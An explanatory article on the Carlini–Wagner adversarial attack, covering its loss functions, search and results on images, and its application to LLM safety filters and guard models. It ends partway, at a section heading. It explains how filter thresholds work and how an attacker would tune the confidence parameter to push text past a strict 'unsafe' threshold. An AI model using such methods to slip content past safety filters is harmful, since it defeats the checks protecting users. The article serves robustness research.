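# Carlini–Wagner attacks on language models, text classifiers and safety filters

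## Text classifiers, safety filters and adversarial examples

The Carlini–Wagner attack is a method for making a neural network give a wrong answer while changing its input as little as possible. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example if it changes the model's answer without changing a person's judgement of the input. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published the attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), a paper about image recognition. Researchers have since applied it to text, and in particular to safety filters, the classifiers that screen a language model's inputs and outputs.

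### From a sentence to a label

A text classifier assigns text one of a fixed set of labels. Suppose a classifier with the labels safe and unsafe receives the question "How do I sharpen a kitchen knife?" The software first splits the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It then looks up each token's embedding in a table. An embedding is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training. The network's layers update each token's vector using information from the surrounding tokens. Finally, the network outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each label.

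Logits can be any numbers, negative ones included. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of label i. Suppose the knife question gets a logit of 2 for safe and −1 for unsafe. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05, and the classifier assigns the label with the higher one. With two labels only the gap matters, so logits of 12 and 9 would give the same probabilities as 2 and −1. Softmax also never changes the order of the scores, which means that anyone who wants to know the label can skip it and compare the logits directly. The Carlini–Wagner attack does exactly that.

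*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a working filter that follows this path closely. Its input is a list of possible labels followed by the text to be judged. The network uses the whole text to compute a vector for each label, and a small two-layer network turns each vector into a logit. The filter applies softmax to labels that exclude each other, such as safe and unsafe. For the 14 categories of harm, several of which may apply at once, it uses a sigmoid, a function that maps each logit separately to a value between 0 and 1, and reports every category whose value is at least 0.5.

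Every possible input is a point in a space with one axis for each number in the input. The classifier divides this space into regions, one for each label, and the decision boundary is the surface between them, where the top two logits tie. The knife question lies on the safe side, and its "safe" logit is 3 higher than the next highest.

The gradient with respect to an input shows which way to move that input towards the decision boundary. It is a list of slopes, one for each input number, and each slope measures how fast the gap between the logits would grow or shrink if that number rose slightly. Training uses the same calculus to adjust the weights, the network's internal numbers, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input. This is straightforward with images, since a pixel can be made slightly brighter. With text, the gradient exists only for the embeddings, and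 a small step away from one token's embedding almost never reaches another's. Much of the later work on language tries to get round this problem.

### Where safety filters sit

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes prompt moderation, which assesses the user's request, from response moderation, which assesses the language model's answer in light of that request. Developers can use either or both. According to the model card for Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, a filter from April 2025, filtering the prompt catches unsafe content before the language model responds, while filtering the output gives the model a chance to handle a bad request well and blocks the answer only if it is unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, filtering the input reduced violations more than filtering the output did, but it also increased refusals more.

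A filter generally needs the prompt to judge a response, because a response often makes little sense alone ("yes, about two cups"). Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* requires developers to include the user's message whenever Llama Guard 4 judges an answer, though the verdict covers only the last message. Anthropic's current design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), uses an "exchange classifier" that first assesses the prompt and then keeps assessing the response, in batches of tokens, while the language model is still producing it.

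The smallest safety filters are encoder classifiers, which process the whole text at once and output labels without writing anything. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters (learned numbers) and labels text "benign" or "malicious". In Meta's sample code, "Hello, world!" gets a malicious score of 0.001. The model accepts only 512 tokens at a time, so Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2*, the classifier is for prompts, not responses. GLiGuard, with 300 million parameters, covers both. On a measure that combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that were correct, Zaratiana and colleagues report 87.7 out of 100 for GLiGuard and 89.4 for the best of the much larger filters they compared. They also report that GLiGuard had up to 17 times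 less delay than the larger filters.

Those larger filters are guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta (2023) made an early and influential one, *Llama Guard*, by further training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on part of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The guard receives a list of forbidden categories, the conversation and an instruction saying whose messages to judge. It writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the categories violated. Each of those two words is a single token, so the probability of the first token serves as the classifier's score. This matters for attacks because the model computes tens of thousands of logits, one for every token in its vocabulary, but the verdict depends on which of two is larger, much as in a small classifier.

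Many more guard models have appeared since then, including Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which has a third label, "controversial", for cases on which policies differ. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents guards that reason step by step from a written policy before giving a verdict. Ordinary classifiers aren't given the policy and have to learn one from thousands of labelled examples, but OpenAI found that those trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the reasoning guards.

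Moderation services are filters that a company runs on its own computers, so customers get scores but not the weights. OpenAI offers one that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, along with a field called "flagged". A developer who requests an answer from a language model can also request scores for both the prompt and the answer. If the answer streams word by word, the scores arrive only after the last word.

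Large providers combine filters because running an expensive one on everything costs too much. In one design that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a smaller classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a classifier roughly three times the size. The larger classifier never examines what the smaller one clears, so the team set the smaller one's threshold to catch nearly everything harmful. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because each one leads to a closer check rather than a refusal.

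### From a score to a block

Someone has to choose a threshold before a filter's score can be used to block text. The card for Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* describes the usual procedure, which is to take the first token's probability as the "unsafe" score and compare it with a threshold. With two labels, a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to equal logits. A stricter developer might block anything with an unsafe score above 0.1. Text then passes only if the safe logit exceeds the unsafe one by about 2.2, so an attacker has to shift the scores further. OpenAI lets its customers choose the threshold and tells them to treat moderation scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic decisions to block.

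Any threshold produces two kinds of error. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) defines the false negative rate as the share of harmful prompts that a filter allows, and the false positive rate as the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. False negatives can give people dangerous instructions, while false positives turn away users such as a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist writing a murder scene. Too many false positives may lead a developer to switch the filter off.

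False positives matter more than their rate suggests because most traffic is harmless. On Meta's own English test set, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. If the same rates held in a service where one output in a thousand is unsafe, then out of 100,000 outputs the filter would catch 69 of the 100 unsafe ones and wrongly flag almost 11,000 safe ones. Ordinary conversation is probably easier to judge than Meta's test set, so there should be fewer false alarms in practice, but the potential volume is why providers start by deciding how many refusals they can tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds for several of their classifiers so that they would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's production traffic in a trial, compared with 0.38% for the previous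 generation.

Lin, You and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect-Guard*, trained Llama Guard 3 to write a short analysis before its verdict and tested it on 1,699 prompts, 754 of them harmful. Recall, the share of harmful prompts caught, rose from 0.663 to 0.863. Precision, the share of alarms that were correct, fell from 0.919 to 0.821. By those rates, the new version caught about 150 more harmful prompts but wrongly flagged about 100 more harmless ones. Lin and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile because a missed prompt can do real harm, while a false alarm is only an unnecessary refusal. That seems right for weapons, but it is less obvious for a health service, where refusing a question can also hurt someone.

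A guard model that gives a score of 0.99 may be right less than 99% of the time. Lek and colleagues argue that training a guard to predict a single verdict token encourages it to rely on a few telltale phrases and makes it overconfident. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, and found 0.138 for Qwen3Guard and 0.088 for their own filter, which compares how well each label accounts for the whole text.

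### Adversarial examples

In 2013 most researchers assumed that a good image classifier would be stable close to the images it already got right. A change too small to see does not turn a bus into a bird, so it should not change the label either. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that this assumption was false. They took an image x that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network assign l to x + r, with every pixel still in its permitted range. The exact problem is hard to solve, so they minimised a substitute:

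c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is large when the network is far from outputting l, and the constant c sets how heavily the size of the change is weighted relative to the loss. They searched over values of c until they found a small change that made the network output l. Carlini and Wagner later kept this structure but replaced the loss.

The method worked on every image the team tried, for every network they studied. In one set of photographs, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered version "ostrich", though each looked the same as the original. The average distortion was 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

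Random noise is far less effective than optimised changes at causing errors. On handwritten digits, optimised changes of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise more than fifteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples occupy rare "pockets" that random sampling around an image will seldom hit, but that optimisation can find directly. Digits altered to fool one small network also caused a second, of a different size, to misclassify 20.3% of them, while stronger random noise caused the second network no errors.

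Researchers disagreed about why such pockets exist. Early explanations blamed the networks' nonlinearity or their overfitting to quirks of the training data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued instead that the networks behave too much like linear functions. In a linear function, the effects of separate changes add up, so thousands of tiny changes, each in the direction that helps the attacker, can change the score substantially. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner thought this explanation appeared to be correct.

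An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. Carlini and Wagner studied only targeted attacks, which are more powerful. For a filter with two labels, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same, because there is only one wrong answer.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the output, which may be a score or only a verdict. Anyone who downloads Llama Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard can mount a white-box attack on it, whereas customers of OpenAI's moderation service have only black-box access. Carlini and Wagner assumed white-box access and argued that this was realistic because earlier work had shown that an attacker without it can train a substitute model, attack that,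 and transfer the results to the target model.

Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives the answer the attacker wanted. When every test prompt is harmful, as in one of the benchmarks that Lin and colleagues use, this rate is one minus the share of prompts the filter detects. The rate depends heavily on how much the attacker may change the text and how many tries count as one attempt, so rates from different papers are rarely comparable. A success against a filter shows only that the text got through, and the language model behind the filter may still refuse.

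Accuracy on a representative test set predicts fairly well how a classifier will perform on ordinary data, where the inputs it gets wrong hardly matter because they rarely occur. A safety filter faces people who search for those inputs, can try again after every failure, and need only one that works. Carlini and Wagner wrote of malware detection that if a slight modification leaves a file malicious but gets it classified as benign, the attacker has "entirely defeated" the classifier, whatever its accuracy on other files. An altered photograph also has to look unchanged to a person, but often no person reads a prompt before it reaches a language model, so altered text may look strange as long as the model still responds to the original request.

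## How the Carlini–Wagner attack works

Carlini and Wagner built their attack to measure how far an input has to move before a classifier gives a particular wrong answer. The greater this distance, the more robust the classifier. An attack can only give an upper limit on the distance. If it succeeds with a change of length 2, the shortest sufficient change is at most 2, but a better attack might succeed with a change of length 1. A weak attack therefore makes a classifier look more robust than it is, so Carlini and Wagner compared several versions of each step before choosing one.

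Carlini and Wagner wrote an attack for each of three common measures of how much an image changes. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that change, and the L∞ distance is the largest change in any single pixel. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), changing 100 pixels by 0.1 each gives an L0 distance of 100, an L2 distance of 1 and an L∞ distance of 0.1. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of these measures matches human perception perfectly. The L2 attack is the main one, and the other two adapt it.

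### From a condition to a quantity

The attacker wants to solve this problem:

minimise ‖δ‖ such that C(x + δ) = t and every pixel of x + δ lies between 0 and 1

Here x is the original image, δ is the change, C(x + δ) is the label the classifier gives to the altered image, and t is the target class. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers some quantity fastest. It can't handle the condition on the label because the label is constant within each region of the input space, so its slope there is zero and gives no direction to step in.

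Carlini and Wagner replaced the condition with a function f that is positive while the attack is failing and zero or negative once it has succeeded. They then added f to the squared distance:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

The trade-off constant c sets how much fooling the classifier counts against keeping the change small. Szegedy and colleagues had attached their constant to the distance, so in their version a larger c meant a smaller change. Here a larger c pushes harder towards the target class. Carlini and Wagner's choice of f is now known as the margin loss:

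f(x′) = max( max over i≠t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i for the altered image x′. The inner part takes the highest logit among the other classes and subtracts the target's. It is positive while another class leads, zero at a tie and negative once the target leads. The outer part sets a floor at −κ, where κ is the confidence parameter. Once the target leads by κ, f can't fall further, and the only way to lower the total is to shrink the change to the image. With κ = 0, the setting Carlini and Wagner used for their main results, going past the decision boundary doesn't lower f.

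For a safety filter with two labels, the inner part is the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" logit. An attacker facing the stricter threshold of 0.1 would set κ to about 2.2, because the "safe" logit must then exceed the "unsafe" logit by that amount.

### A linear example

Suppose an input consists of just two numbers, which can take any value. The source class, the one the classifier gives at the start, leads the target by 5 logits, and no other class comes close. Raising the first number by 1 closes the gap by 3 logits, and raising the second by 1 closes it by 4. The gradient of the margin is therefore (3, 4), which has length 5. Until f reaches its floor, the attack minimises

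δ₁² + δ₂² + c(5 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂)

Setting the slope in each direction to zero gives the best change, δ = c · (1.5, 2), which points along the gradient and has length 2.5c.

With c = 0.1 the change is (0.15, 0.2), which closes the gap by only 1.25 logits. The source class still leads by 3.75, so the attack fails. With c = 0.4 the change is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and reaches the boundary exactly. Raising c further makes no difference as long as κ is 0, because f has reached its minimum and a longer change would only add distance. If κ is 5, the target has to go from 5 logits behind to 5 ahead, which takes c = 0.8 and a change of (1.2, 1.6), with length 2. The notes in *l2 attack*, a modified copy of the L2 code, describe the same trade-off, in which higher confidence gives examples that are farther away but more strongly misclassified.

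The example also shows why the same value of κ has different effects on different models. Multiplying every logit by 10 doesn't change the classifier's labels. The source class now leads by 50 and the gradient is (30, 40), so the attack reaches the boundary with the same change and a c of 0.04. But a κ of 5 now requires a change of length 1.1 instead of 2.

### Staying within the range of valid images

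Each pixel in a real image must stay between 0 and 1. The simplest way to ensure this is to take a step and then reset any pixel that has left the range. This can work badly with optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps, because the reset changes the starting point of the next step. Another option is to put the limits inside f, so that a pixel's stored value can exceed 1 while the network receives exactly 1. The search can then get stuck, because small changes to the stored value no longer affect the network, so the slope is zero.

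Carlini and Wagner chose to change variables. They let the optimiser adjust a new number wᵢ for each pixel and computed the pixel from it:

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, so the pixel value is always between 0 and 1. A w of 0 gives mid-grey, 2 gives about 0.98 and −2 gives about 0.02. Pure black and pure white would need an infinite w, so the code for the L0 attack (Carlini 2016, *l0_attack.py*) shrinks the pixel values very slightly before converting them to w.

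Resetting produced slightly smaller changes than the tanh change of variables. On random targets in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the margin loss gave an average change of 3.41 with resetting, 3.47 with tanh and 4.11 with the limits inside f. The advantage of tanh is that it works with any optimiser. Carlini and Wagner used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable using past gradients. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions but took much longer.

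### Searching for c

Nobody knows the right c for an image in advance, so the attack tries several. If one value fails, the next round uses a larger one, and if it succeeds, a smaller one. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while values above 1 always did but gave larger changes. Because a real network isn't linear, a large c does harm that it didn't do in the example. The first steps lower f as fast as possible, regardless of the distance. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest c that works is usually a good choice. In 70% of cases it gave a change within 5% of the best they could get from any c, and in 98% of cases within 30%.

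In their experiments to choose f, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of this binary search with 10,000 steps of Adam in each, or 200,000 steps for one image and one target. Most of these steps were probably unnecessary, since Adam came within 5% of its best result in the first 1,000 steps 92% of the time.

Gradient descent can also get stuck in a local minimum. To reduce this risk, the attack starts from several random points around the original image, none farther from it than the closest adversarial example found so far.

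The last step is rounding. An image file stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, but the optimiser works with continuous values. Earlier attacks changed pixels by about 10%, so rounding rarely mattered. Carlini and Wagner often made changes so small that rounding could undo them. When it did, they greedily changed one pixel value at a time until the attack worked again, and this repair never failed. Rounding is much more likely to break an attack on text, because tokens lie so far apart.

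### Why logits work better than probabilities

The margin loss was one of seven objectives that Carlini and Wagner compared on 1,000 MNIST examples. They tested each with a random target class, the wrong class that was easiest to reach, and the one that was hardest. These are their results with the tanh variable, with average changes calculated over successful attacks only.

| Objective | Success, random target | Average change | Success, hardest target | Average change |
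|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 |
| Gap between probabilities | 44% | 3.22 | 18% | 2.93 |
| Gap between probabilities, smoothed | 44% | 3.47 | 17% | 3.09 |
| 0.5 minus the target's probability | 55% | 4.03 | 24% | 3.55 |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 | 100% | 6.42 |
| Gap between logits (margin loss) | 100% | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 |
| Gap between logits, smoothed | 100% | 3.53 | 100% | 6.20 |

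Most earlier attacks used cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the desired class. Cross-entropy never failed, but it needed the largest changes in these columns, and Carlini and Wagner call it the worst performer. The gap between probabilities, its smoothed version and the 0.5 objective failed about half the time on random targets and about 80% of the time on the hardest ones. Their average changes look small only because the averages leave out the difficult cases.

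The difference in size may also be smaller than it looks, because the comparison of objectives probably reports squared distances. It lists an average change of 3.47, but in the paper's main results the L2 attack needs an average of only 1.76 for random MNIST targets. If the distances are squared, cross-entropy's changes were about 12% longer than the margin loss's, rather than 25%.

Carlini and Wagner explain the failures by the difficulty of finding a c that balances f against the distance term. In the linear example the change was c times half the gradient, so a single c can work for the whole search only if the gradient stays roughly the same size. Logits come close to meeting this condition. Along a straight line from an original image to an adversarial one, the target's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Softmax turns that line into an S-curve that is nearly flat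 at the start, where the target's probability is close to zero, and steep near the boundary. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ (one millionth) at the original image and 2⁻¹ (a half) at the closest adversarial example. The search therefore needs an enormous c to start moving, but near the boundary the same c overwhelms the distance term, and the search moves in whatever direction lowers f fastest. For the 0.5 objective, they needed an average c of a million.

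Carlini and Wagner apply this explanation to cross-entropy too, but it fits less well there. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to the target's logit is the target's probability minus 1, which is close to −1 at the start of a targeted attack. Taking the logarithm cancels the flat part of the S-curve. This may be why cross-entropy always succeeded, and why the other logarithmic objective came within about 3% of the margin loss on random targets. The formula printed for that objective takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive, so Carlini and Wagner must have run something slightly different. An objective that uses probabilities can therefore still work, as long as its slope doesn't get too close to zero.

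In an untargeted attack, cross-entropy does go flat at the start. The attacker there tries to raise the loss on the correct class y, and Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write its gradient as

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ over i≠y of pᵢ∇zᵢ

where the p's are probabilities, the z's are logits and ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the input. If the classifier is almost certain of y, then p_y is close to 1, every other probability is close to 0 and each term nearly vanishes. The computer may round what remains to exactly zero. Croce and Hein found this at almost every input number of one published image classifier, which made it look far more robust than it was. Dividing all its logits by a constant, which changes none of its labels, was enough to give a much more accurate estimate. The gradient of the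 margin loss is just the difference between two logits' gradients and contains no probabilities that could shrink it.

On most models, the choice between cross-entropy and the margin loss matters less. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) puts the usual difference between them at a few percentage points or less. However, the developers of one defence reported a much larger gap in their own tests, where cross-entropy succeeded 8.5% of the time and the margin loss over 32%, with the same limit on the size of the change. In those tests, the size of cross-entropy's gradient varied by several orders of magnitude, while that of the margin loss tended to vary by no more than one order of magnitude.

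The choice of loss also affects how far past the decision boundary an attack can go. According to *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020), attacks that use cross-entropy can't produce examples whose logits exceed a certain limit, but attacks on the logits can. An attacker who wants a large margin, for example to clear a strict threshold, therefore has good reason to prefer the margin loss and a high κ.

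One weakness of the margin loss is that it depends on the scale of the logits. The L2 attack can compensate by searching for c, but many later attacks have no such constant. Croce and Hein note that extreme scaling could in principle severely weaken the margin loss too, and they proposed dividing the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. They tested the losses on 43 image classifiers trained to resist attack, using projected gradient descent, which takes repeated steps while staying within a fixed distance of the original. In the version of the attack that most often did best, the classifiers kept an average accuracy of 54.84% against cross-entropy, 50.42% against the margin loss and 50.47% against the new ratio. On individual models, the margin loss did up to 21% worse than the ratio and never more than 5% better. The ratio needs a third logit, so it can't be used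 without modification on a filter whose only labels are safe and unsafe.

### Changing as few pixels as possible

The number of changed pixels is always a whole number, so it has no useful gradient. The L0 attack therefore runs the L2 attack repeatedly on a shrinking set of pixels. At first, every pixel may change. After each success, the L0 attack multiplies the size of each pixel's change by the gradient of f at that pixel to estimate how much the pixel contributed. It then freezes the pixel that contributed least at its original value and runs the L2 attack again on the rest. When the L2 attack fails, the L0 attack returns the last successful image.

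In the linear example, the L2 attack changes the two numbers by 0.6 and 0.8. These changes contribute 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 logits and 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 logits, so the attack freezes the first number, which contributes less. The second number must then change by 1.25 to close the gap of 5 logits alone. The new change is longer than the original, but it affects one number instead of two.

When Carlini and Wagner ignored the gradient and froze the pixels with the smallest changes, the attack altered 1.5 times as many pixels as when they multiplied the changes by the gradient. The method still doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set, because it never unfreezes a pixel that looked useless early on but might have been useful later.

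Running the L2 attack hundreds of times would be slow, so Carlini and Wagner took some shortcuts. Each run starts from the previous run's solution rather than from the original image. The attack sets c to a very small value and doubles it until it succeeds, instead of using binary search. The paper describes freezing one pixel per round, but Carlini's code freezes a group, whose size depends on the square root of the number of pixels still changed. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit have changed, it can freeze nine at once. The code also checks that the scores it receives are logits, and stops with an error if they look like probabilities, meaning they all lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

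### Keeping every change small

The L∞ distance causes a different problem. It depends only on the largest change to any pixel, so a penalty on it reduces only that change. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49. The next step reduces the first change but lets the second grow to 0.51, the step after that does the reverse, and the search oscillates without making progress.

Carlini and Wagner replaced the distance with a penalty on every change that exceeds a cap, τ:

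minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(δᵢ − τ, 0)

All the large changes now shrink together. The cap starts at 1, which allows any change. Whenever the attack finds a solution in which every change is below the cap, it multiplies the cap by 0.9 and starts again from that solution. It stops when it can no longer find such a solution. The cap takes about 40 rounds to fall to 0.013, a typical result on small photographs. As in the L0 attack, c starts very low and doubles until the attack succeeds.

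In the linear example, the best L∞ solution changes both numbers by 5/7, or about 0.71. This is smaller than the largest change in the L2 solution, which is 0.8, but the total length of the change is slightly greater.

### Results on images

Carlini and Wagner tested the attacks on 1,000 images each from MNIST, the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and the larger photographs of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They compared each attack with the best earlier methods for the same distance.

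Carlini and Wagner compared their L0 attack with the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), which works in the opposite direction, starting with no altered pixels and adding the most useful pair at each step. They compared their L2 attack with DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary. Because DeepFool is untargeted, they used their own results on the easiest target for this comparison. They compared their L∞ attack with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same amount in the direction given by the sign of its gradient, and with a version that does this in many small steps. The table shows success rates in brackets where they were below 100%.

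| Distance and target | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, random target | Carlini–Wagner | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| | JSMA, better version | 45 | 58 | (0%) |
| L2, easiest target or untargeted | Carlini–Wagner | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| | DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| L∞, random target | Carlini–Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| | Fast gradient sign | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
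| | Iterative gradient sign | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |

The Carlini–Wagner attacks succeeded on every image, even with the hardest targets. With random targets, the average L2 change was 1.76 on MNIST, 0.33 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on ImageNet. JSMA's success rate on ImageNet was zero because checking all pairs of pixels in such large images would take about 2³⁶ operations per step. The L0 attack changed 410 pixels on ImageNet, under half a percent of the image, compared with 16 of 784 pixels, or about 2%, on MNIST.

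The advantage was large for L0 and L2 and modest for L∞. Carlini and Wagner write that their attacks found closer adversarial examples for every distance and every dataset, but on the easiest CIFAR-10 targets, iterative gradient sign needed an average change of 0.0078 and their attack needed 0.0092. They also write that on ImageNet they could obtain any label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel. That is one step on the scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.004. The average change was 0.004 for untargeted attacks, 0.006 (about one and a half steps) for random targets and 0.01 (about two and a half) for the least likely class. One step was evidently enough for some images and targets but not for all, though even two or three steps are very hard to see.

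Most MNIST digits altered by the L2 attack looked unchanged, though making the network classify a 7 as a 6 left visible marks. The L0 attack's changes were easier to notice because a few pixels had to change a lot. Carlini and Wagner also started from a completely black image and found the smallest change that would make the network classify it as each digit. When JSMA's inventors tried this, a person could recognise several of the target digits. With Carlini and Wagner's stronger attacks, none was recognisable, even though the network classified each image as its target digit.

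### Cost and later comparisons

None of the attacks took more than a few minutes per image, which is fast enough for an attacker. But the L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier methods, which matters to a defender who wants to generate adversarial examples continually during training. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes the Carlini–Wagner attack as the state of the art for small L2 changes but impractical for training because it takes too many steps. The paper's own attack, DDN, handles the direction and length of the change separately.

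Carlini released the code for all three attacks on a page called *Robust Neural Network Attacks*, and several software libraries have since added their own versions. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, limiting each to 2,000 passes through the network per image. The original search could use 400,000, with a forward and a backward pass in each of 200,000 steps. Each attack was scored by how close it came to the smallest changes that any of the attacks had found, with 100 as a perfect score. Against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, the best Carlini–Wagner version for L2 scored 96 and the leading attack scored 98.9. Against a classifier with a certified defence, which comes with a mathematical guarantee for small changes, the best version scored 60.3 and the leader, DDN, scored 88.7. The limit on passes favours attacks designed for a short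 search, and the test does not show how the original would do with its full number of steps.

Scores depended more on the software used than on which of the good attacks was chosen. On the undefended classifier, the five library versions of the L2 attack scored 96, 95.8, 95.5, 84.8 and 65.3. Cinà and colleagues traced part of the variation to code that computes the gradients of the two logits separately, which takes two backward passes instead of one and so uses up the allowance sooner. A researcher who reports that a model resists the Carlini–Wagner attack may therefore have tested it with a much weaker program than the one Carlini and Wagner wrote.

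The L2 attack remains a common benchmark. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) uses it as the strong test of a medical imaging network, alongside the fast gradient sign method. Newer attacks of the same family, which look for the smallest sufficient change, are also used to show how a classifier's accuracy falls as the limit on the size of the change rises. An attack with a fixed limit only shows accuracy under changes up to that size. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of limit can reverse a comparison between defences. When they varied the L2 limit on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking.

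## What the attack showed about early defences

Carlini and Wagner first used their attack to test defensive distillation, a training method that had cut an earlier attack's success rate from about 95% to 0.5%. They described it as one of the few defences at the time that offered strong protection. Their attack succeeded against it on every image.

### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to shrink neural networks. A large network, the teacher, labels the training data, and a smaller one, the student, learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) used the method for security, with a student the same size as the teacher. Distillation uses a version of softmax that first divides every logit by a number T, called the temperature. A temperature of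 1 gives ordinary softmax, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. At T = 100, the knife question's logits of 2 and −1 would give probabilities of 0.507 and 0.493.

The defender trains the teacher at a high temperature T and records the probabilities, called soft labels, that it gives each training image at temperature T. The defender then trains the student on the soft labels at the same temperature. Once in use, the student classifies new images at temperature 1.

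Soft labels carry more information than ordinary ones. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", whereas its ordinary label would be just "7". Papernot and colleagues expected a student trained on soft labels to fit its training data less tightly, so that small changes to an image would affect its output less.

Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation against JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels a lot, using 100 images from each dataset and nine targets per image. At a distillation temperature of T = 100, JSMA's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Distillation also raised the number of CIFAR-10 test images with an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰ from 8 to 7,908 out of 10,000. Papernot and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had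 become smoother, and wrote that it was "not clear" how an attacker who knew about the defence could adapt to it. A follow-up, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), reported that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method.

### Why the older attacks failed

Carlini and Wagner traced the tiny gradients to the change of temperature between training and use. During training, softmax divides every logit by T, so the student learns to make its logits about T times larger. On their MNIST network, the absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and to 482 with it, at T = 100. The logits are not divided when the student is in use, so a gap of 3 between two logits becomes a gap of about 300, and the losing class's probability drops from 0.05 to about 10⁻¹³⁰. The smallest positive value that a 32-bit number can hold is about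 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the probability to zero, and usually the gradient as well. Papernot and colleagues also used 32-bit numbers, so many of the gradients they counted as below 10⁻⁴⁰ were probably zero.

Multiplying every logit by 100 can leave an attack that follows the gradient of the probabilities with no direction to move in, but it doesn't change the decision boundary, so adversarial examples remain as close as before. On distilled networks, the method of Szegedy and colleagues made no progress with its original loss but worked with the margin loss. Dividing the logits by the distillation temperature T before the softmax would also have fixed it.

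One version of JSMA already used logits, and it failed for a different reason. It accepts a change to a pixel only if the target class's logit rises and the sum of the other logits falls. If a change raises the target's logit by 10 but also raises the least likely class's logit by 15, JSMA rejects it, even though the least likely class still has almost no chance of being predicted. Distillation magnifies all changes in the logits, including these irrelevant ones. The fast gradient sign method kept failing even after the division by T, and Carlini and Wagner said they couldn't explain why.

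### What the logit-based attack found

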